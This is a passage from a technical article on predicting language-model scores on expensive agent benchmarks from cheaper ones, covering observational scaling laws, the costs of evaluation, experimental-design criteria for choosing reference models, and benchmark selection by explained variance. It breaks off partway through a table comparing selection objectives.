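# Choosing Benchmarks and Reference Models for Low-Cost Forecasts of AI Capabilities

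## How scores on some tests predict scores on others, and what the prediction costs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. Asking a model one multiple-choice question often costs less than a cent, but running it on one task in an agent benchmark, where it takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can cost a dollar or more. To avoid paying for an expensive test, forecasters can use benchmark score prediction, which estimates a model's score on that test from its scores on cheap ones, using a formula fitted to the scores of earlier models that took both.

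A researcher can estimate a new model's score on an expensive benchmark from its scores on cheaper ones. GAIA, for example, tests AI assistants on questions that call for web search, reasoning and the use of tools. Its public part has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of one full pass as of June 2026 as $122 for GPT-5.5, $297 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,305 for Claude 5. If a few dozen older models have already taken both GAIA and cheap tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the researcher can fit a formula that predicts a model's GAIA score from its scores on the cheap tests. The researcher can then give the new model only the cheap tests and use the formula to estimate its GAIA score.

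GAIA is the target benchmark in this example, the cheap tests are the predictor benchmarks, and the older models are the reference models. Their results form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It usually has many gaps, because few models have been run on every benchmark.

### The cross-model fit

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) develops a version of this fit that later papers extend or use for comparison. Its starting point is a problem with ordinary scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common estimate of compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama-2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion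 tokens, the estimate is 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Such laws work within a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. They transfer poorly between families because the same compute produces more ability with some data and training recipes than with others. Most families have only three to five members, too few to fit a reliable curve, and the compute used for closed models such as GPT-4 is not public. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of ability derived from benchmark scores. They called the result an "observational" scaling law because it relies on observations of existing models and needs no new training.

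The fit has three parts. The first reduces each model's benchmark results to a few capability scores:

**B(i, m) ≈ g(i) · S(m)**

Here B(i, m) is the result of model m on predictor benchmark i, S(m) is a short list of capability scores for that model, and g(i) is a matching list of weights for the benchmark. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Ruan and colleagues found the weights by principal component analysis, which subtracts each benchmark's average and then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. That combination is the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. A model's position along each component is one of its capability scores. Once the weights are known, a new model's capability scores can be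 calculated from its benchmark results with simple arithmetic.

The part that does the predicting links capability scores to the target:

**logit E(m) ≈ b · S(m) + a**

E(m) is the model's error on the target, scaled between 0 and 1, and logit E is the logarithm of E/(1 − E). The weights b and the constant a come from a regression on the reference models. Undoing the logit gives an S-shaped logistic curve, with scores moving slowly near the floor and ceiling and quickly in the middle. Before the observational approach, Owen had found this curve to be the most accurate link between model scale and benchmark performance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Ruan and colleagues also allowed the curve a height slightly below 1 to make room for a non-zero floor, though in most of their fits the height was exactly 1.

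The remaining equation ties the capability scores back to compute:

**S(m) ≈ t(f) × log C(m) + v(f)**

The coefficients t and v are specific to each family f, so a family that makes better use of its compute has a steeper or higher line. Predicting a new model's target score from its other scores does not require this equation, so the method works for models whose compute is unknown. The equation matters for forecasts about models not yet trained. It assumes that all members of a family follow one line, which Ruan and colleagues list among their limitations. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) later proposed a scaling law, also built on latent capabilities, that explicitly allows for differences between families.

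A fitted example shows what the formula does in practice. For AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues published this rule, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and Y standing for the AgentBench score:

**logit of Y (after a small floor correction) = 2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-C + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37**

MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande test commonsense reasoning. A hypothetical model that scores 0.70 on all seven has a predicted AgentBench score of about 0.18. Raising its HumanEval score to 0.90 increases the prediction to about 0.26, while the same rise on HellaSwag increases it only to about 0.19. Because the predictors overlap heavily, a regression can give one of them a negative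 weight to offset the others. The small negative weight on GSM8K is therefore not evidence that mathematical skill makes models worse agents.

### How few numbers describe a model

Ruan and colleagues collected results on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models before any training to follow instructions) from 21 families. Three components, used as capability scores, accounted for about 97% of the variance in the results, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is close to a weighted average of all the tests, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. A table of results like this has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per model are enough to nearly reproduce it.

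These percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they depend on which models are included. Llama-3 70B had nearly 50,000 times the training compute of the smallest model, Pythia 70M, and with gaps that large, general strength is bound to account for most of the variation in scores. A group of models closer in strength would probably show a weaker first component. Still, other studies have found similar patterns. Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards and three factors explained 82% on another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that two factors work best for a table of recent frontier models.

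Low rank makes it possible to predict scores with few tests and few reference models. If three numbers capture nearly all the differences between models, a new model needs only enough tests to estimate those three numbers, and further tests of the same kind mostly average out noise. To connect the capability scores to a target, the forecaster has to estimate three weights and a constant, and perhaps the height of the curve. A modest number of reference models is enough for this, provided they differ enough from one another. Estimating a separate free weight for each of several hundred questions would require several hundred reference models, or some further assumption to compensate for having fewer.

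The forecast is reliable only if the target test draws on the same capabilities as the predictors. A high share of explained variance among the predictors does not guarantee this. When Ruan and colleagues forecast scores on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast missed the actual trend. They suggested that their eight benchmarks covered the necessary skill poorly.

Their other tests went better. In the main design, they fitted the curve on 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the 30 models with more. On several tasks that earlier work had called "emergent", because the ability seemed to appear abruptly at some size, predictions from capability scores had much smaller errors than predictions from compute. For the agent benchmarks, they held out the top tenth of models, and the curve fitted to weaker models came close to the scores of GPT-4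 and Claude 2. This is encouraging, though it rests on very few held-out models. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, but visibly off for mathematics problems under plain prompting. None of this work covered fine-tuning or heavy computation at answering time, and the method does not correct for benchmark questions that leak into training data.

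### Measuring the error

Whether a forecast "came close" depends on the measure. All the measures below use models held out of the fitting. Ruan and colleagues held out the strongest models. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out testing, holding out each model in turn, fitting on the rest, and pooling the errors. This makes better use of a small pool of models, but it is an easier test because most held-out models have both stronger and weaker models in the fit.

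For example, five held-out models might score 20, 35, 50, 62 and 70 points, against predictions of 22, 34, 53, 66 and 55. The first four predictions are within 4 points of the actual scores, but the last is 15 points too low.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Square each error and take the average | 51 (or 0.0051 on a 0-to-1 scale) |
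| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Ignore the signs and take the average | 5 points |
| Median absolute error (MedAE) | Ignore the signs and take the middle value | 3 points |
| R² | 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the actual scores from their mean | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Replace scores by ranks, then compute the ordinary correlation; 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse | 0.9 |
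| Pairwise ranking accuracy | Share of all pairs of models that the predictions put in the right order | 9 of 10 pairs |

The one bad miss accounts for most of the MSE but barely changes the median. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer medians because a few large misses would otherwise obscure the typical error. A forecaster worried about underestimating an unusually capable model should also look at the large misses.

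R² has a different weakness. It measures errors relative to the spread of the actual scores, so the same five-point error gives a high R² when the models' scores vary widely and a low one when they are similar. Ruan and colleagues used MSE partly because R² becomes noisy when the test set is small.

Predictions can also be more accurate for scores on one benchmark than on another, yet rank the models less accurately. Song and colleagues' predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a mean absolute error of 2.1 points and a rank correlation of 0.67. For GAIA, the error was larger, at 5.8 points, but the rank correlation was better, at 0.79. This is probably because the models' SWE-bench scores were close together, so even a small error could reverse the order of two models.

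### Where the money goes

The bill for a forecast has two main parts. Each reference model must take the target benchmark, unless its score is already public. Each new model must take the predictor benchmarks. (The reference models need predictor scores too, but for popular tests these are often public.) Roughly, then:

**total cost = reference models × price of the target + new models × price of the predictors**

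The cost of running a benchmark is the number of questions times the cost per question times the number of repeat runs. A forecaster can save money by running fewer reference models on the target benchmark, running new models on fewer predictor benchmarks, or asking fewer questions within a benchmark.

The target test can be very expensive to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, a web-browsing test called Online Mind2Web. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Hugging Face's April 2026 survey, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, gives a range of $7.80 to $2,829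 for one GAIA run. It also estimates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times, enough for statistically credible results, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

The price of a given level of performance has fallen, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, partly because the models being tested have grown larger.

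Part of the variation in price comes from the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* page, the model scores 68% on GAIA for $562 with one scaffold and 25% for $1,474 with another. A target score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and mixing reference scores from different scaffolds adds an error that no choice of predictors can remove.

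Predictor benchmarks can cost little per question but still be expensive to run in full. Song and colleagues list the cost per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as between $0.38 and $1.89 on four agent benchmarks, and about a cent or less on most of 19 simpler ones. But some of the simpler benchmarks are very long, and the paper's figures imply that running all 19 in full would cost roughly $900, compared with about $600 for SWE-bench Verified and just over $60 for GAIA. Running the target benchmark directly would therefore cost less than running every predictor in full, unless the same predictor scores were used to forecast many targets.

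Proposals for saving money differ mainly in which of these quantities they reduce. Ruan and colleagues use fewer reference models, which they choose by V-optimality, a criterion from experimental design. Other researchers run only a few benchmarks and infer the scores on the rest, or run only a fraction of a benchmark's questions. Song and colleagues replace agent tasks with about a hundred questions from other tests, to avoid the expense, delay and complex set-up of full agent runs. According to the survey from Hugging Face, shortening agent benchmarks saves much less than shortening ordinary ones.

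## The case for choosing reference models by experimental design

The developer of a new and expensive test has no scores on it at first and must choose which existing models to run. Running every available model would give the most data, but a dozen can determine the four or five unknowns of the fitted curve quite well if their capabilities differ enough. Their public scores on ordinary benchmarks already show how much they differ.

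Ruan and colleagues chose their reference models with optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics for deciding which measurements to take when only a few are affordable. Their criterion, V-optimality, uses only the candidate models' capability scores. A forecaster can therefore pick the reference models before paying for any runs of the target, and reuse them for the next target.

### What V-optimality minimises

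Suppose that a model's target score is a weighted sum of its capability scores plus an error. For the whole pool of models:

**y = Sb + e**

Here y lists the target scores, b lists the constant and the weights, and e lists the errors. S is a table with one row per model, and each row has a 1 for the constant followed by that model's capability scores. The standard theory, as in *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Computing Optimal Approximate Designs of Experiments* (2018), assumes that the errors of different measurements are uncorrelated and have the same variance, σ².

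A forecaster who runs the target on only a subset M of the models estimates b by least squares, choosing the weights that make the sum of squared errors on M as small as possible. The solution is

**b̂ = (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹S_Mᵀy_M**

S_M and y_M are the rows of S and y for the models in M, and the raised T swaps rows and columns. Putting S_M b + e_M in place of y_M shows that b̂ equals the true b plus (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹S_Mᵀe_M. Only that last term is random. Its covariance matrix, which records the variance of each estimated weight and how the errors in different weights move together, simplifies to

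**Cov(b̂) = σ²(S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹**

The prediction for a model with row s is s b̂, and its variance is σ² s(S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹sᵀ. Adding this up over every model in the pool gives

**σ² Tr(SᵀS(S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)**

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (The step works because the products sᵀs, added over all models, make up SᵀS.) V-optimality picks the subset with the smallest trace. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (2026) gives the same criterion as an average, divided by the number of candidates, which leaves the ranking of subsets unchanged.

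The target scores y do not appear in the final expression because they affect the estimated weights but not their uncertainty. The noise level σ² is also unknown, but it multiplies the value of every subset equally. When M is the whole pool, the trace equals the number of unknowns, which is the lowest value any subset can reach. If M has fewer models than there are unknowns, S_MᵀS_M has no inverse and the fit is impossible.

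### A worked example with five models

This illustrative example is an original calculation and does not come from the cited papers. Suppose five models have capability scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With the column of ones, SᵀS is diagonal with entries 5 and 10. For the pair {−2, 2}, S_MᵀS_M is diagonal with entries 2 and 8, so the criterion is 5/2 + 10/8 = 3.75.

The forecaster wants to predict a stronger model, with capability 4. Its row is (1, 4), and for the same pair the variance of the prediction is (1/2 + 16/8)σ² = 2.5σ². The last column of the table converts this factor into a standard error, assuming that a typical model lies 4 points off the line.

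| Reference models | V-optimality criterion | Variance factor at capability 4 | Standard error at capability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1.8 | 5.4 points |
| {−2, 2} | 3.75 | 2.5 | 6.3 points |
| {−1, 1} | 7.5 | 8.5 | 11.7 points |
| {0, 1} | 25 | 25 | 20.0 points |
| {1, 2} | 45 | 13 | 14.4 points |

Two models at the ends of the range give nearly as good a forecast as all five, while two models close together give a poor one wherever they are in the range. A small change in either of two nearby points tilts the line through them a lot, and the resulting error grows the further the forecast extends beyond them. Here, forecasting a strong new model from the two strongest existing ones gives more than five times the variance of forecasting it from the widest pair.

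The objective as Ruan and colleagues print it uses only the capability scores. Without a column of ones, the criterion is 2 for {1, 2} and 5 for {−1, 1}, which reverses their order. Anyone repeating the procedure for a fit with a constant should include the column.

The example also shows a risk in following the criterion too literally. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so with only the two end points the forecaster can't tell whether the relationship is curved or one of the models is unusual. A design needs more models than unknowns, even where the formula shows little benefit from the extra models.

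### The 2024 experiment and its lists

There are about 52 billion ways to choose 12 models individually from a pool of 47. Finding the exact optimum is also NP-hard in general, as *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) notes, so no known method stays fast as the pool grows. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by including or excluding whole model families. They checked all of the roughly 2.1 million combinations of the 21 families against a limit on the number of models. They also expected other researchers to find whole families easier to interpret and more natural to adopt.

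The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, after removing it from the predictors. They prompted the models in three ways. The plain prompt contained a few solved examples. The chain-of-thought prompt contained eight examples with the reasoning written out, and the models wrote out their own reasoning before answering. The third version added self-consistency, so each model produced five lines of reasoning per question, which were combined into a final answer. For each version, the researchers kept their usual split, fitting a curve to the weaker models and using it to predict the performance of the 30 stronger ones.

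The full fit used all 47 weaker models. As more models were chosen by V-optimality, the error on the stronger models fell quickly to about the level of the full fit. This error is a geometric average of the mean squared errors for the three ways of answering. With 12 models, the curves already followed the trends for all three, and the appendix reports convergence at a little over eight models. Randomly chosen models gave much larger errors, and their curves were still poor with 16 models.

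This result is clear but narrow, because it covers only base models on one mathematics benchmark. An agent benchmark normally requires instruction-tuned models, and the experiment does not show how many of those a forecaster would need. The appendix plots for random selection also come from a single random seed, so they cannot show how often a random set would do well.

The make-up of the pool probably explains much of the gap. In Ruan and colleagues' table of models, 29 of the 47 weaker models belong to five early families (Pythia, OPT, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J and XGLM), and all 29 score close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. A random set of 12 contains about seven of them on average. These models very likely sit near the bottom of the GSM8K curve too, which leaves only about five to show where it rises. A simpler rule, such as drawing at random within bands of capability, might have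 closed part of the gap, but the comparison with purely random choice doesn't test that.

Ruan and colleagues also published lists of recommended models for studying new prompting and post-training methods. They chose from all 77 models and always included Llama-2, which they considered the most representative and widely used family at the time. The lists are now mainly of historical interest because every model on them dates from May 2024 or earlier. Each column of the table below shows one list, with the model sizes included from each family. The last row shows how many models on each list were among the 30 held out in the experiment, judging by their training compute.

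| Family | 8 models | 12 models | 20 models | 8 models up to 7B | 12 models up to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | – | – | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | – | 1.3B, 6.7B, 33B | 1.3B, 6.7B, 33B | 1.3B, 6.7B | 1.3B, 6.7B |
| Falcon | – | 1B, 7B, 40B, 180B | 1B, 7B, 40B, 180B | – | 1B, 7B |
| Gemma | – | – | – | – | 2B, 7B |
| Llama | – | – | – | 7B | 7B |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B | 7B |
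| Llama-3 | – | 8B, 70B | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | – | 8x7B | – | – |
| MPT | 7B, 30B | – | 7B, 30B | 7B | 7B |
| Phi | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | – | – | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 |
| Qwen | – | – | 7B, 14B, 72B | 7B | 7B |
| Members from the held-out group | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 2 |

The experiment therefore did not validate any of the recommended lists. The 12-model list is the same size as one of the tested sets, but it includes seven models that the tested set was used to predict. The evidence supports the selection procedure but does not give an error for any particular list. The lists may well work better than the tested sets, because they include stronger models, which shortens the extrapolation. A forecaster today would rerun the selection on current models anyway, which Ruan and colleagues' published code allows.

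### Where the assumptions are weakest

Errors are probably not independent for models of the same family, which share training data and methods. If Falcon 7B does better on the target than its capability scores suggest, Falcon 40B probably does too. When the errors of m models have pairwise correlation ρ, the group is worth only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models for estimating an overall level. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, four Falcon models count as 1.6 independent models, and the whole 12-model list counts as about six. The slope is affected less, since an error that all members share cancels out in comparisons within the family. But a search over whole families selects the models whose errors are most alike, and a list of single models from 12 families would give more protection against shared errors for the same number of runs.

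The errors also differ in size. On a test with 165 questions, such as GAIA, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.9 points for a model that scores 50% and 2.3 points for one that scores 10%.

A more serious difficulty is that V-optimality, as used here, assumes a straight line, while the fit is an S-shaped curve. A model that scores near the floor of the target gives almost no information about where the curve rises. Suppose the five models in the example have true target scores of 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%, which lie on a logistic curve, and the noise in the scores is equal. Recalculating the criterion with the slope of this curve at each model changes the ranking. The value for {−2, 2}, the best pair for a straight line, rises from 3.75 to more than 1,100, while the value for {0, 1} falls from 25 to 3.8. Approximations break down at values as large as 1,100, but the conclusion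 still holds that a wide spread of capability helps only where the target scores also spread out.

Statisticians have tools for this. *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm* notes that its methods extend directly to "locally optimal" designs for nonlinear fits, which are optimal for one assumed set of parameter values. Wang, Yu and Singh (2016), in *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models*, developed fast approximate selection for linear regression and extended it to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. But the forecaster must now guess the curve, and a good guess requires some target scores. A reasonable compromise is to run a few widely spread models first, fit a rough curve, and use it to choose the remaining models. This gives up the convenience of one fixed list for every target.

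V-optimality also averages the variance over the models already in the pool, although forecasters are usually interested in stronger ones. In the table of five models, the criterion is lower for {0, 1} than for {1, 2}, but {1, 2} gives the better forecast at capability 4. The same conflict arises when a forecaster adds a third model to {−2, 2}. Adding −1 or adding 1 lowers the criterion by the same amount, to about 2.9. But at capability 4, adding 1 cuts the variance factor from 2.5 to 1.9, while adding −1 leaves it unchanged.

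*The Approximation Ratio* defines V-optimality for any chosen set of prediction points, so a forecaster can replace SᵀS with the same product for the models they want to forecast. For a single new model, this criterion becomes what *Optimal subsampling designs* (2023) lists as c-optimality, which minimises the variance of one particular combination of the weights. The new model's capability scores come from the cheap predictor benchmarks, so the forecaster can run those first and use the scores to choose reference models. For models that don't exist yet, the forecaster has to guess the scores.

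All of these criteria measure variance but not bias, the error that comes from fitting a line or curve of the wrong shape. In its tests, *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* compared methods by design criteria rather than prediction error, because most of the prediction error came from the linear model's poor fit. A set of reference models can be optimal by these criteria and still give bad forecasts if the target depends on an ability that the capability scores leave out.

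Finally, the 2024 procedure limits the number of models but ignores how much compute each one takes to run, so Falcon 180B and Falcon 1B each count as one model. Ruan and colleagues mention total inference compute as an alternative limit that would be easy to add, but their published lists do not use it.

### Choosing pilot training runs by cost and expected gain

Work on a neighbouring problem puts the price into the selection. Before training a large model, developers train many small ones and fit a scaling law to the results, and these pilot runs can themselves cost millions of dollars. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, treat the choice of pilot runs as a budget problem. The forecaster has a pool of possible runs with known costs and wants accurate predictions in a target region of larger runs that are too expensive to explore. Their method, SL² (short for "Scaling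 Laws, Spend Less"), picks one run at a time:

1. Run the cheapest candidates first, 2.5 times as many as the law has unknowns.
2. Fit the law from 64 different starting points. With little data, several quite different fits may match the results about equally well. Group the fits that make similar predictions for the target region, and give more weight to groups that match the data better.
3. For each remaining candidate, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty about the target region. One part of this is the uncertainty within each group of fits, and the other is the disagreement between groups.
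4. Score each candidate with the formula below, carry out the highest-scoring run that the budget allows, and return to step 2.

**score = (reduction within groups + reduction between groups) / cost^0.4**

The within-group part is V-optimality over the target region, using the slope of the curve in place of a straight line. Locally optimal designs rely on a single guess at the curve, and the between-group part addresses this weakness. If two curves agree on all the small runs but diverge on large ones, the most useful run is one whose result would tell them apart.

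Li and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with a total of 65 scaling laws, covering vocabulary size, learning rate and the mixture of training data, among other things. The pools held from 36 to 2,702 candidate runs that earlier researchers had completed, so Li and colleagues could reveal results one at a time without new training. The table shows the R² in the target region, averaged over the eight tasks. The budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of the full pool for six tasks, and 20%, 35% and 50% for the two whose runs are closer to each other in cost.

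| Selection rule | Lowest budget | Middle budget | Highest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimality (least overall uncertainty in the unknowns) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimality aimed at the target region | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| All runs in the pool | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both rules that aim at the target region beat random choice by a wide margin. This result is better evidence for experimental design than the 2024 experiment, because it covers many laws and ten repetitions of each method. On average, however, SL² adds little to V-optimality. Most of the gain seems to come from aiming at the right region, refitting after each run and allowing for cost. The 2024 procedure did none of these, but the V-optimal rule in this comparison did all three.

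The averages combine very different results across tasks. At the highest budget, SL² reached an R² of 0.98 for vocabulary size but only 0.22 for learning rate and batch size, a task on which even the full pool gave only 0.04. Li and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when performance changes abruptly at a scale the pilot runs do not reach.

A selection that uses only a fraction of the full pool's compute can give better forecasts than the whole pool because the scaling laws are only approximately right. Hundreds of low-compute runs pull the curve towards small models, where its shape may differ from the shape at large scale. Avoiding these runs is not enough, though. Fits to the higher-compute half of each pool averaged 0.61, and fits to the lower-compute half 0.32, compared with 0.79 for SL². The full fit is therefore a convenient standard of comparison for a benchmark forecaster,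 but a smaller selection can beat it. This also qualifies the lesson of the five-model example, because very weak reference models reduce the variance of a forecast but may add bias if the relationship is different at the bottom of the range.

The treatment of cost is also worth copying. When Li and colleagues ignored cost, SL² spent too much on expensive runs early on, and its average R² at the lowest budget fell from 0.27 to −0.35. When they divided by the full cost, it chose too many cheap runs, and its average R² at the highest budget fell from 0.79 to 0.68. Dividing by cost raised to the power of 0.25 or 0.4 worked well. These exponents were tested on training runs, whose costs differ enormously, and the best exponent for benchmark runs may differ.

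### Choosing released models to evaluate

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, apply a design of this kind to existing models. To estimate how good a model can get for a given amount of training compute, they fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that about 98% of models should fall below. Evaluating thousands of models to find this curve is expensive, so they evaluate only a subset, chosen by I-optimality, which minimises the average variance of predictions.

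The method repairs several of the weaknesses of the 2024 procedure. It uses the slope of the S-shaped curve, based on a first fit to about four models: two at the extremes of compute and up to two near the steepest part. It takes a model's number of parameters as its price. It also divides the range of compute into bins and rewards an even spread:

**value of a set = −(average variance over the bins) + λ × (sum over bins of the logarithm of the number of models chosen)**

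Here λ sets the importance of balance, and a small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite for empty bins. Starting from the first few models, the method repeatedly adds the model that raises this value most per parameter, until the budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves on models from one period and checked them on models from the next. They report that about 20% of the full budget nearly recovered the full-data curves, and that 5% was enough for two of the six benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning).

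An unsigned re-analysis, *A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers*, reproduced the pattern from the released data and also compared the designed sets with random sets of models of the same total size. Averaged over six benchmarks, the curves from the designed sets lay 4.5 points from the full-data curves at 5% of the budget and 2.2 points at 20%. The curves from random sets lay closer, at 3.1 and 1.8 points. The designed sets did better only at 100% of the budget, where there is little left to choose. This is weak evidence, since the author is anonymous and each random figure averages only three draws, but it does not support the idea that the design itself produced the savings.

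The re-analysis had 3,663 usable evaluations to draw on, which helps explain the result, because even a small random sample contains models from most of the range. The curve also depends on the best models at each level of compute, which the design can't identify because it uses only compute and size. Dividing by the full parameter count may also have hurt the design, as dividing by the full cost did for Li and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues had a much smaller pool in which most models were near the floor, so a random dozen could easily miss the informative ones.

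## The case for choosing benchmarks that stand in for the others

Choosing reference models well lowers the cost of fitting a forecast, but developers must still run every new model on the predictor benchmarks. A developer who tests fifty versions of a model pays to run those benchmarks fifty times. Because the benchmarks overlap so much, the developer could run only a few of them in full, choosing those whose scores best predict the others.

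*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) gives a method for choosing benchmarks that stand in for the others. It selects columns of the score matrix, whereas V-optimality selects rows. The method needs earlier models' scores on the candidate benchmarks, and it treats every unselected benchmark as a target. The selected set is therefore more useful for predicting a new model's whole profile of scores than for predicting a single number.

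### The prediction formula

Smola puts all scores on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average model. The only other ingredient is R, the table of correlations between benchmarks across the earlier models. Let K be the selected benchmarks and U the unselected ones. The prediction for a new model is

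**predicted z_U = R_UK R_KK⁻¹ z_K**

Here z_K contains the model's standardised scores on the selected benchmarks, R_KK contains the correlations among those benchmarks, and R_UK contains their correlations with the unselected ones. With one selected benchmark, the formula multiplies the model's standardised score by that benchmark's correlation with each unselected one. With several, the inverse of R_KK corrects for their overlap, so that information they share isn't counted twice.

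For example, suppose a suite has six tests. Tests A, B and C correlate 0.9 with each other, and D and E correlate 0.8. D and E correlate only 0.2 with A, B and C, and F correlates with none of the others. A developer runs only A and D on a new model, which scores one standard deviation above average on A and half a standard deviation below average on D. The formula predicts that the model will score 0.89 standard deviations above average on B and C and 0.35 below average on E, but it can only predict an average score on F.

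The formula is the conditional mean of a multivariate normal distribution, which is the expected value of the missing scores given the known ones. Benchmark scores do not follow that distribution, and Smola's tests rejected it for all 57 subjects of MMLU. But the formula is still the best linear prediction for any distribution with the same correlations. Two other methods of filling in the score matrix did no better on the three largest of Smola's four main matrices. Fitting the model to logits of the scores, the transformation Ruan and colleagues used, made little difference to the better selection rules on MMLU and made them perform worse on the sparser matrices.

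When the score matrix has gaps, Smola estimates the correlations with the EM algorithm. The algorithm fills each gap with its expected value, re-estimates the correlations from the completed matrix, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This assumes that whether a score is missing does not depend on the score itself, which is doubtful when developers choose which results to publish.

### Why squared error leads to explained variance

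Suppose that w lists the weights for predicting benchmark j from the selected benchmarks. Since every standardised score has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

**1 − 2 w R_Kj + w R_KK wᵀ**

The weights w = R_jK R_KK⁻¹ make this as small as possible and leave an error of 1 − R²(j | K), where

**R²(j | K) = R_jK R_KK⁻¹ R_Kj**

is the share of benchmark j's variance that the selected benchmarks explain. For a suite of N benchmarks with k selected, the R² that a forecaster can expect on the unselected ones is the average of these shares over the N − k benchmarks in U. A selected benchmark explains itself completely and counts as 1, so if F_EV is the sum of the shares over the whole suite,

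**expected R² = (F_EV − k) / (N − k)**

For a fixed number of benchmarks, the set with the highest value of the sum F_EV, the explained-variance objective, has the lowest expected squared error. This objective follows directly from the choice of error measure, and the other three objectives in Smola's comparison are in effect substitutes for it.

| Objective | Value of a selected set K | Benchmark that greedy selection adds next |
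|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Sum over all j of R²(j \| K) | The one that most reduces the total unexplained variance |
| Facility location | Sum over all j of the highest correlation between j and a member of K, with negative correlations set to 0 | The one that most improves the benchmarks' best stand-ins |
| Entropy | log det R_KK | The one that the selected set predicts worst |
| Mutual information | ½ (log det R_KK + log det R_UU − log det R) | The one that the selected set predicts badly but the other unselected benchmarks predict well |

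The "det" in the table is the determinant. The determinant of a correlation matrix is 1 when the benchmarks are unrelated and close to 0 when some of them nearly duplicate others.

Facility location is named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It scores each benchmark by its single best stand-in, whereas explained variance also counts what several selected benchmarks predict together. If facility location uses squared correlations instead of plain ones, its value never exceeds the explained variance, and the two are equal when one stand-in per benchmark is enough. Facility location is also simpler to compute because it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

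A forecaster with only one target should choose benchmarks that maximise the R² of that target, which is one term of the explained-variance sum. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) studies this variable-selection problem. In the invented suite, someone interested only in E should run D first, although A predicts the suite as a whole better.

### What each objective picks

All four objectives start the invented suite with A. (B and C would do equally well, and entropy needs a tie-breaking rule, because every standardised benchmark has the same variance at the start.) They differ on the next pick:

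| Second test | Gain in explained variance | Gain in facility location | Variance left unexplained by A (entropy picks the highest) | Gain in mutual information | Share of variance explained on the four unselected tests |
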